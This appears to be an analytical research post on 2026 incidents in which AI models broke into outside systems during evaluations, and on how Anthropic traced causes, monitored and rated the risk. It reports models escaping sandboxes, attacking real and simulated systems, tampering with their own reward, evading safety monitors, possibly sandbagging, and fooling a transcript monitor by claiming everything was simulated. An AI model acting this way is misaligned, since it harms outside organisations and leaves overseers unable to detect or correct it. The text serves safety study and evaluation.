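Casar's main criticism is hard to dispute. Nobody can prove what Anthropic would have found later, but the January incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic wrote in August that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those in third-party environments, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards. If it had sampled 5% of runs, it would have had about a 30% chance of picking at least one of the seven runs in the four incidents, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. However, Anthropic did search once it had a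 reason to, and it published incidents that the organisations it reached had not noticed.

Anthropic has since tested whether its monitors would catch the first three incidents. The live monitors it built afterwards catch them reliably, but like OpenAI's, they were built with hindsight. An existing type of monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, did worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, the reasoning helped instead, and the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A developer that monitored only the reasoning or only the actions would therefore have missed one of these two incidents.

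## Anthropic's search for a cause in training

In August 2026 Anthropic suggested that the way it had trained its models was part of the reason they had attempted intrusions. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each consisting of a task, the software the model works in, and a rule for scoring the result. Some environments have flaws, and a model can learn to earn reward by exploiting them instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a scoring rule checks only that a program passes its tests, a model can earn full reward by rewriting the tests.

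Anthropic suspects that flawed environments it failed to fix contributed to its incidents, and that fixing the others may have prevented worse ones.

### What each claim would need

Both claims compare what happened with what would have happened under other conditions. Suppose Anthropic's models caused four incidents. They would have caused one if every environment had been sound, and ten if nobody had checked the environments. The remaining flaws would then account for three incidents, and quality control would have prevented six. But if the models would have caused four incidents in all three cases, neither the flaws nor the checks affected the number. Anthropic has seen only the four incidents, which are consistent with both possibilities.

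Anthropic would need to train a production model only on sound environments, and find that it behaved better in situations like the incidents, to show that flawed environments contributed. Showing that quality control prevented something worse would require adding the environments that reviewers removed to a production model's training and finding that the model behaved worse. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, reviewers might have removed obvious flaws that taught the models little and left subtle ones that caused the harm.

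Counting incidents cannot refute either claim, because Anthropic could read a summer with few incidents as a sign that its quality control works and a summer with many as a sign that it needs more quality control. Levitt and March described advocates of a policy reasoning this way. Anthropic says it doesn't consider cheating in training the only cause.

### The February rollback and the April freeze

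Anthropic had been building tools to detect reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the model's tendency to cheat only late in training. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had picked up the habit in other training environments that did mention one. It also repeatedly exploited a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the habits appeared, and changed the environments.

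Anthropic got feedback quickly because the behaviour was visible in the model's text. But ending that branch of training meant it could not see whether the habits would have led to anything worse. A developer can recover some of this information by keeping the abandoned checkpoint and running the same safety evaluations on it and its replacement.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated review flagged possible problems, but a person had to rule on each flag. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, wrote a specification for environments and rewards, and added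 protections against training on the chain of thought. They flagged over 10% of environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs.

The 10% figure shows that flaws were common, but it doesn't measure how much the models learned from them. A broken task that never gives a reward may do little harm, while a single exploitable task that the model attempts often may do a lot. The share of all reward that a model got by cheating would be more informative.

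Anthropic made these changes together, so if behaviour improved afterwards, it would be unclear which of them had helped. In the same month, its security team began a company-wide effort to harden its systems, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A fall in escapes after April could therefore come from better containment. The timing of the incidents doesn't show which explanation is right, because the January incident came before both the repairs and the security work, and the earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dates from April, probably too early for the repairs to have affected the model involved.

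### How reviewers learn to ignore correct alarms

Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Such dismissals can become routine. Anthropic does not say how many of its flags were false.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with 180 sound ones. A reviewer who investigates all 260 flags carefully will find that 69% are false. The checks take time, and the people who built the environments want them back in use. As the reviewer comes to expect false alarms, they look less closely. Experience does little to correct this habit, because returning a flawed environment to training has no immediate, noticeable effect.

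The mistakes also make the monitor look less accurate than it is. If reviewers rightly dismiss the 180 false flags and wrongly dismiss 20 correct ones, they will record 200 of the 260 flags (77%) as false positives, which will give the next reviewer even more reason to distrust the monitor.

A second person could break this cycle by rechecking a random sample of the dismissed flags. In the example, one dismissed flag in ten was correct, so a sample of 50 would reveal about five mistakes. Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working to make its monitors more precise. It will need more precise monitors because stricter criteria alone would make each false alarm take more work to dismiss.

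Anthropic's new live classifier blocks escape attempts during tests and alerts a human. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical commentary on the company's August post, similarly cautions that the classifier gives Anthropic a chance only if the human "looks for real".

### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic had earlier evidence that cheating in training can lead to worse behaviour. In 2024 it reported that models could generalise from training in simpler settings to tampering with their own reward. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper in which a model trained on real coding environments began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

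*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, by Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes the new experiment. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments. A model had already hacked some of them during a real training run, and reviewers had found the others to be hackable. The researchers then tested the variant in simulations based partly on the UK AI Security Institute's incident and the attack on Hugging Face, with another language model simulating the tools.

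The variant strongly pursued high scores and would do harm to get them. Anthropic reports that it tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons if that satisfied a grader, and repeatedly try to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

Anthropic ran the same hacking simulations on the model from before this training and on several released models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. In September it published figures for one scenario, a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The model had a task it could not complete honestly. To get the answer, it had to take over a package manager, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and use a stolen credential to read private data. The researchers made each exploit easy so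 that the test would measure willingness more than skill. They also planted a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack.

The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%, which is about what 50 runs would give. The eight production models, including the released Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, never attacked it. If each production model also had 50 runs, any one of them could still have a true attack rate of up to 6% by the rule of three, but the difference from the variant is far too large to be chance.

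### From concentrated exposure to ordinary training

The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that the extra training caused the behaviour. Researchers could separate the effect of the flaws from that of the extra training itself by giving another copy the same amount of training on repaired versions of the 80 environments.

The experiment provides less evidence about production models, because the variant's extra training consisted entirely of environments that Anthropic knew were exploitable, which make up a much smaller share of ordinary training. Production models had also encountered some of the 80 environments, since a model had hacked them in a real run, but none carried out the simulated attack.

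The results for Mythos 5 fit the theory poorly. It never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but it usually took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's other hacking scenario, which is closer to Mythos 5's real incident. If a weaker form of the same cause explained its behaviour, one might expect it to attack the simulated Hugging Face at least occasionally. The theory could still be right, because a weaker form may not be enough to make a model complete such a long series of steps, but there could also be another cause. Testing the 80-environment variant in the other hacking scenario would help to evaluate the theory.

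The experiment only partly supports the claim about quality control. The 80 environments are the kind that Anthropic's monitoring and reviewers find, so removing them plausibly helps. To measure how much, Anthropic would have to put them back into an otherwise normal training run, in the proportions that would have occurred without any checks.

The number of flawed environments may also be a poor measure of exposure. Anthropic has found that a model trained on examples of cheating does not learn to cheat if the training prompts ask it to cheat. The same exploit could therefore affect a model very differently depending on the instructions in the prompt.

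### What the training records contained

For its September assessment, Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased (or motivated) reasoning, but found no single root cause. Milder versions were fairly common. Across five models, a classifier flagged about 2% to 4% of training episodes as cases where the model recognised a rule and then argued its way round it. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the training environments were not directly rewarding this reasoning.

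This does not rule out the flawed environments as a cause. The 80-environment variant worried Anthropic because cheating on tasks had led to other kinds of misbehaviour. A count of biased reasoning would not detect a cause that works this way.

Anthropic also looked for Mythos 5's excuse that harmful actions were acceptable because the surroundings were simulated. It found the excuse in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks that involved operating a computer or website. Some of these tasks were flawed and their intended solution was unavailable, so the model tried guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other people's accounts or making up data. This fits the suspicion about flawed environments. But Opus 5 behaved far better in the later simulations, even though late in its training it was using the excuse slightly more often than Mythos 5 had on one group of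 such tasks (about 0.21% of episodes, compared with 0.14%).

Training environments without exploitable flaws could also have contributed. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. Anthropic thinks this may bias its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. Fixing exploitable tasks would not remove this bias.

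The text used to train models is another possible cause. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training a model on documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to cheat can make the model more or less likely to cheat. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced an earlier problem, Claude's blackmail threats, to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

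### Two versions of Mythos 5

The most direct evidence about a single safeguard concerns alignment environments, which reward a model for respecting limits. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and Anthropic rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early alignment environments and one without them. The second was also penalised during training for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. OpenAI had also had to weigh weak evidence of a problem against a clear user preference when it released GPT-4o.

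Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake and believes the removal probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. But the two versions also differed in whether training penalized asking questions, and such a penalty could itself teach a model to press ahead without checking whether it has permission. Comparing the versions therefore cannot show how much harm came from the missing environments.

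A later experiment better isolates the effect of the alignment environments. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained a copy from there with a larger set of these environments. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through training | about 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | about 4.1 |
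| Copy trained with more alignment environments | about 2.8 |

If the two branches otherwise had the same training, the additional environments lowered the score by about 1.3 points. That is encouraging, but each branch was trained only once, and Anthropic's experience with the two versions shows that separate training runs can differ by chance. Testing each model many times does not reduce this uncertainty. The result also comes from adding alignment training, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing exploitable tasks.

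### Graded doses

To estimate how much ordinary exposure contributes, researchers could train several copies of a model, with flawed environments making up 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 100% of the training mix. They would replace the flawed environments they removed with repaired versions, so that every copy got the same amount of training on similar tasks.

The number of runs needed to test a lower dose depends on the shape of the curve between these points. Suppose the full dose produces attacks in 38% of runs. If the rate rises in proportion to the dose, a 10% dose would produce attacks in 3.8% of runs. If it rises with the square of the dose, the rate would be 0.38%, and if flawed environments have no effect below some threshold, it could be zero. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 3.8% takes about 80 runs without an attack, and ruling out 0.38% takes about 800.

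Researchers could get more information from each run by also counting milder behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes examples, such as Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these actions significantly less severe than the intrusions. Counting them would help explain the intrusions only if both have the same causes. A dose experiment could test this by checking whether the milder actions and the intrusions become more frequent together.

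Experiments of this kind need not take months. In a separate project, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 spend 60 hours trying more than 50 ways of fixing alignment failures in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further reinforcement learning. They might fade, and so might the effects of a short dose experiment.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

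Another approach, which machine learning researchers call ablation, is to train a model with every safeguard, then train copies that each lack one. Safeguards that overlap complicate the result. Suppose four versions of a model take severely harmful actions at these rates:

| Flawed environments | No alignment environments | With alignment environments |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 80% | 45% |
| Repaired | 50% | 30% |

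Compared with training that has both safeguards, leaving the flaws in raises the rate by 15 points, and dropping the alignment environments raises it by 20. Doing both raises it by 50, more than the sum, because each safeguard partly makes up for the absence of the other. If either one were enough alone, removing them one at a time would make both look useless. Researchers therefore also need to test a version that lacks both safeguards, just as OpenAI needed to test its changes to GPT-4o together.

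They also need repeated training runs. If the rate of harm varies between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 8 points, a 15-point gap between two single runs is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With four runs of each version, the same gap would be about 2.7 standard errors. Repeating full training runs of a large model that often is probably too expensive, so developers would have to use smaller models or branch off late in training, and then argue that the result carries over to full training runs of the large model.

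### Replaying incidents with single changes

Replays like those in Anthropic's September assessment take much less compute because they need no new training. In one set, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the scope of its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity creates momentum that can override instructions.

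Tests that edit a model's reasoning need a control for the edit itself. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real into the reasoning of its internal research model, the model backed off every time, compared with 5.5% of the time without an edit. But a neutral insertion also raised the rate, to 14%, so part of the change may have come from interrupting the model's reasoning.

These replays keep the model the same, so they identify causes in the situation. Anthropic also replayed the same situations with different models. At the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing malicious software, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays and Opus 5 held back in all of them. In the internal research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. If cleaner training had made newer models safer in every situation,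 Opus 5 should not have done so much worse than an older model. Anthropic chose these moments because a particular model had misbehaved there, so other models would tend to look better at them even if they were no safer in general.

Production models differ from one another in too many ways for these replays to identify a cause in training. Researchers could combine the two methods by replaying the incidents with versions of one model that differ by a single training change, such as the two branches from Mythos 5's shared checkpoint.

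An outside investigation by METR may add evidence. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to study the incidents, with access to employees and a wide range of transcripts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that this work was under way. METR can look for patterns in the records, but finding out which patterns were causes would require Anthropic to train new copies of its models.

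## Anthropic's risk reports: written judgement beside measured scores

Anthropic had to judge how dangerous its models were before it knew why some of them had broken into other organisations' systems. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, calls for a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 report, published three weeks after Anthropic found the first incidents, rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February.

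Staff reach a rating like this through a written argument, not directly from a test. The argument weighs test scores, incidents, safeguards and the staff's own expectations. Some of that material is quantitative, and some is narrative evidence, meaning evidence in words about particular events, such as transcripts and incident accounts.

### What a risk report contains

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. A system card describes one model at its release, whereas a risk report covers all of the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and the safeguards around them. The report considers four kinds of catastrophe: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations, and automated research that advances technology dangerously fast. For each, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen,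 what its models can do and what might prevent it, and then rates the risk.

Anthropic had tried the format in a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April and covered one new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Together, the reports give four ratings of roughly the same risk, which Anthropic first called sabotage and now calls misalignment in high-stakes settings.

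| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

For now, readers can judge these ratings only by the arguments for them, because nobody can score them the way OpenAI scores its forecasts of misbehaviour. Suppose "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe between one report and the next, and "low" meant 1%. A period without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely under either rating (99.9% and 99%). It would take about 77 such periods, or 19 to 38 years of reports, to double the odds that the lower rating was right.

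### Eight claims about misalignment

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through them one by one. They fill in a formula:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment. The first is misalignment it already knows about. The second is unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs. The third is unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

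| Claim | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | Numbers |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Narrative |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Both |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Narrative |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Both |
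| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Narrative |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Narrative |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Narrative |

For claim 1, Anthropic tested whether its models could reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of their chain of thought, disguise their actions or misbehave only on selected occasions. The models did badly, but a model with strong covert abilities might conceal them in these tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and could deliberately underperform.

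Claim 2 depends on how Anthropic interprets what its models have done. Anthropic had seen them take harmful actions to get through difficult tasks, and judged that they were trying to finish the task and had no wider goal. Someone has to read the transcripts to check that judgement, because counting the actions doesn't show why the models took them.

Claim 3 has four supports. The first is that earlier models showed no sign of hidden goals in long use, but Anthropic gave this less weight in April because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in ability than previous releases. The second is experiments in which researchers deliberately try to train a misaligned model, and these do produce rates. The third is Anthropic's examination of its training process. In April it reported that a check of training environments had caught numerous faults, though it had not measured how effective the check was.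 The fourth is the alignment tests, which Anthropic argues are only partly undermined by evaluation awareness. Thezvi replies that evaluation awareness would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case the tests are for.

Anthropic is less confident in claim 4, and thezvi finds the support for it weak and based mostly on the company's experience. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the milder kind, because the context that triggers it could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

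One argument in Claim 5 is that a model would have to think about a serious plan many times to carry it out, while a monitor needs to catch it only once. If the monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching the plan at each of 100 steps, it will catch it 99.4% of the time. But if there is a one in five chance that the monitor can't recognise this kind of plan at all, the figure falls to about 80%, and more steps would hardly raise it. One of Anthropic's monitors had such a blind spot when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything around it was simulated.

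Thezvi rejects claim 6 because safeguards are unlikely to stop pervasive misalignment that has escaped detection. The claim is worded cautiously, but vague wording causes another problem when the claims are multiplied together. If "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 1% and safeguards prevent 80% of the harm, multiplying 1% by the remaining 20% gives 0.2%. If it means 5% and safeguards prevent 60%, the result is 2%. Both readings are reasonable, and the tenfold difference could easily separate "very low" from "low".

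Claim 7 is a judgement that eight pathways represent the danger well enough. The pathways include models deliberately doing poor safety research, poisoning their successors' training data, and copying themselves out of the company. Thezvi objects that Anthropic designed its safeguards with these pathways in mind, so success against them shows little about threats nobody has thought of. The section also leaves out honest mistakes, and he points out that most of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

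Anthropic covers claim 8, which concerns people who deliberately corrupt a model, for instance by planting poisoned text in its training data, in less than a page. Thezvi noticed that Anthropic rates this risk "low", not "very low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so on his reading the overall rating had to be at least "low" even without considering the incidents.

### Raising a rating because of uncertainty

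Anthropic instead attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It said its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain of them.

It can sound odd to publish a rating that differs from the conclusion of one's own argument, but it makes sense if the incidents are evidence about the argument. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it has a serious flaw. With 98% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is

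0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

If confidence in the argument drops to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 0.6%, even though the argument itself hasn't changed. Doubt raises the estimate because the true risk could be much higher than 0.1% but only slightly lower. Anthropic had good reason for doubt, because it had relied on monitoring that missed three intrusions, which were found only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

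The adjustment's weakness is that outsiders cannot see how large it was or how Anthropic chose it. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic argued both for and against the increase. An adjustment for uncertainty is also sound only if it can lower the rating as well as raise it, so Anthropic needs to state in advance what would lower it. Otherwise a future reduction could reflect a few months without incidents, or commercial pressure.

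Thezvi reports that Anthropic says many of the other claims depend on claim 1. The most useful evidence for a lower rating would therefore be poor performance on tests of covert ability that models demonstrably do not recognise as tests. Claim 5 would be stronger if monitors reliably found planted incidents written by people who had not built the monitors. It would also be stronger if a search of known sensitivity found no new intrusions during a reporting period.

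Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added the fourth intrusion and the replays that cast doubt on the models' own accounts. This evidence gave the higher rating more support than it had when Anthropic chose it.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test saturates when models score so high that it can no longer measure improvement. Suppose one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and its successor solves all 50. The successor might be slightly or vastly better. It might also be no better, since a model with a true success rate of 96% would get a perfect score about 13% of the time.

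When models failed at tasks much easier than a researcher's job, Anthropic could infer that they could not do the job. Once models saturate these evaluations, the scores no longer support that inference, but they don't show that the models can replace a researcher either. Anthropic then has to rely on other evidence, which is often softer.

This had already happened in February, when Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that most tests of autonomous ability had saturated and that the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not replace a researcher, up to 17% of similar staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level used for the rule of three. The survey measured opinions about the model, and respondents may have shared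 the same mistaken reason for theirs.

METR (2026) judged this evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's small size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Correcting the error barely changes the result (with 15 answers instead of 16, the 17% becomes 18%), but such a mistake can make readers doubt the rest of the evidence. More importantly, METR thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

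METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. The lack of reports is some evidence here, because a company or laboratory that had automated a whole field of research would be hard to overlook.

By August, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic said its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, rated the risk from automated research "low", and was less confident in this rating than before. Some of its other measures still left room for higher scores. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, thezvi gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. These scores don't show what level would be dangerous, so someone has to judge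 that.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive non-public data, agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is supposed to trigger action without an argument, but when the tests that would show a crossing have saturated, the company and its reviewers again have to argue about whether the models have crossed it.

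### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also discloses a failure that no score had revealed. Anthropic's released models run with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could stop even a relatively unskilled attacker.

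Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February report. It has since corrected its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

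A search that finds no misuse is better evidence than an absence of complaints, but how much better depends on how likely the search was to find misuse if it had happened. Suppose there was a 5% chance beforehand that someone had misused the gap. If the search would have found misuse 80% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would have found misuse only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4%. Anthropic can use the red-teaming to measure this, because contractors deliberately asked for dangerous help. If it knows how many such conversations took place, it can work out what share of them Sonnet 5 flagged.

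The manual check was least thorough for red-teaming conversations, where it matters most. Anthropic acknowledges that before April an attacker could probably have got hired by a vendor for red-teaming, a job in which dangerous questions attract no suspicion. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations. Even if all 30 were harmless, about 35 of the 378 could be real misuse by the 95% standard. Reading the other 348 would take a few people a few days.

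Even if the search missed nothing, a clean record among contractors doesn't show that the filters are unnecessary. If one person in 100,000 would try to build a weapon given the chance, a group of 50,000 would have about a 61% chance of including no such person, while 100 million members of the public would include about 1,000. The record also doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards worked, since the relevant one was off. And transcripts don't record what people did with the answers afterwards.

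Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but it sensibly concludes that the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about. It learned of another in April, when an outside tip led it to contractors who had obtained an access key and used models they were not supposed to use. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

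### The dispute over anecdotes

Many claims in a risk report depend on accounts of what particular models did, and some researchers distrust such accounts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers and compares it with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn language.

In a famous story from that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a word for swan, but she may just have named the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers.

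Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. Researchers rely too much on anecdotes. They often leave out control conditions, so they cannot tell whether a model would have done the same thing without the supposed motive. They also describe behaviour in terms that assume an intention, and they lack a clear theory of what scheming is.

These objections are serious, and the 2026 incidents illustrate all of them. Somebody picks a striking transcript from thousands of dull ones and presents it without the total. Controls can change the interpretation. In Anthropic's replays, even a neutral insertion into a model's reasoning made it back off more often. Wording can also change the interpretation. "Mythos 5 pretended to believe it was in a simulation" and "Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation and carried on" describe the same text, but only the first makes a claim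 about what the model believed. Anthropic has at least tried to supply some theory. The August report discusses misalignment and its varieties at length, but defines misalignment as a property of a model's computation that need not be observable, which makes it hard to test for.

Defenders of narrative evidence can reply that a single case can prove that something is possible. When malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on real systems, the incident showed, without a control group, that a model under test could harm outsiders. A developer that had put the probability of such harm at zero would have to revise its estimate.

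Transcripts also show why a model behaved as it did, which an average such as an attack rate does not. After reading one transcript, Anthropic suspected that faulty software had kept an early version of Opus 4.6 from giving up. It then tested this explanation with replays that gave the model a working way to quit.

So the two sides disagree less than it seems once the question is specific.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that cannot |
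|---|---|---|
| Can this happen? | One well-documented case | A modest number of clean tests |
| How often does it happen? | Counts from a sample that resembles real use | A collection of striking cases |
| What made it happen? | Comparisons that change one thing at a time | The model's own explanation |
| What should researchers test next? | Transcripts, incident accounts, testers' unease | Scores on tests that already exist |
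| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Judgement that draws on all of these | Any of them alone |

Summerfield and colleagues' objections are strongest against claims about frequency and motive. This is a problem for the August report, which supports claims 2 and 4 mainly with experience. Both claims are about expected harm, which depends on frequency, and claim 2 also depends on why models misbehaved. Anthropic uses its incidents more convincingly when it treats them as a reason to doubt its own argument, because a single counterexample can justify doubt.

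### What outsiders made of the reports

Thezvi at first doubted that the reports would be worth much and now says he was wrong. Anthropic revealed alarming things that it didn't have to, and he found the August report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst. He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice if its models behaved badly, since it had overlooked their intrusions.

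A report also has less force if the company can change the rules it reports against. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an earlier commentary by thezvi, called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The August report provides an example. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web notes that Anthropic thinks its models may give significant uplift to such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but the change makes earlier and later ratings hard to compare.

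Anthropic also asked a copy of Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section, with access to internal documents, code and Slack channels. The model took 24 minutes and described the section as candid and largely faithful. But it objected that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not publish the incident. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models, though this one had seen far more of the record than most outsiders.

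The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the reports but had not done so by August. METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed the review to be published and removed nothing. METR saw much more for its November review of automated research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

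## Incident and near-miss reporting across companies

Anthropic bases its risk reports mainly on what it has seen of its own models, but other companies may have seen dangers that it has missed. For example, Anthropic began searching for intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have incident reporting systems, so they don't rely on public announcements to learn from each other. People who know of an accident or near miss report it to a central body, which looks for patterns and warns others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines such systems in nine US industries to work out which features might suit AI.

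### What ten developers can see together

Suppose a certain kind of serious event happens to each AI developer once in five years on average. If events are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of exactly k events when λ are expected is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

For one year, this gives:

| | One developer | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 18% | 86% |
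| Chance of at least two | 2% | 59% |

The second event matters because investigators can compare it with the first and see which circumstances recur. A developer on its own would wait ten years on average for that second event. If the developer released a new model every four months, it would replace its model about 30 times during the wait.

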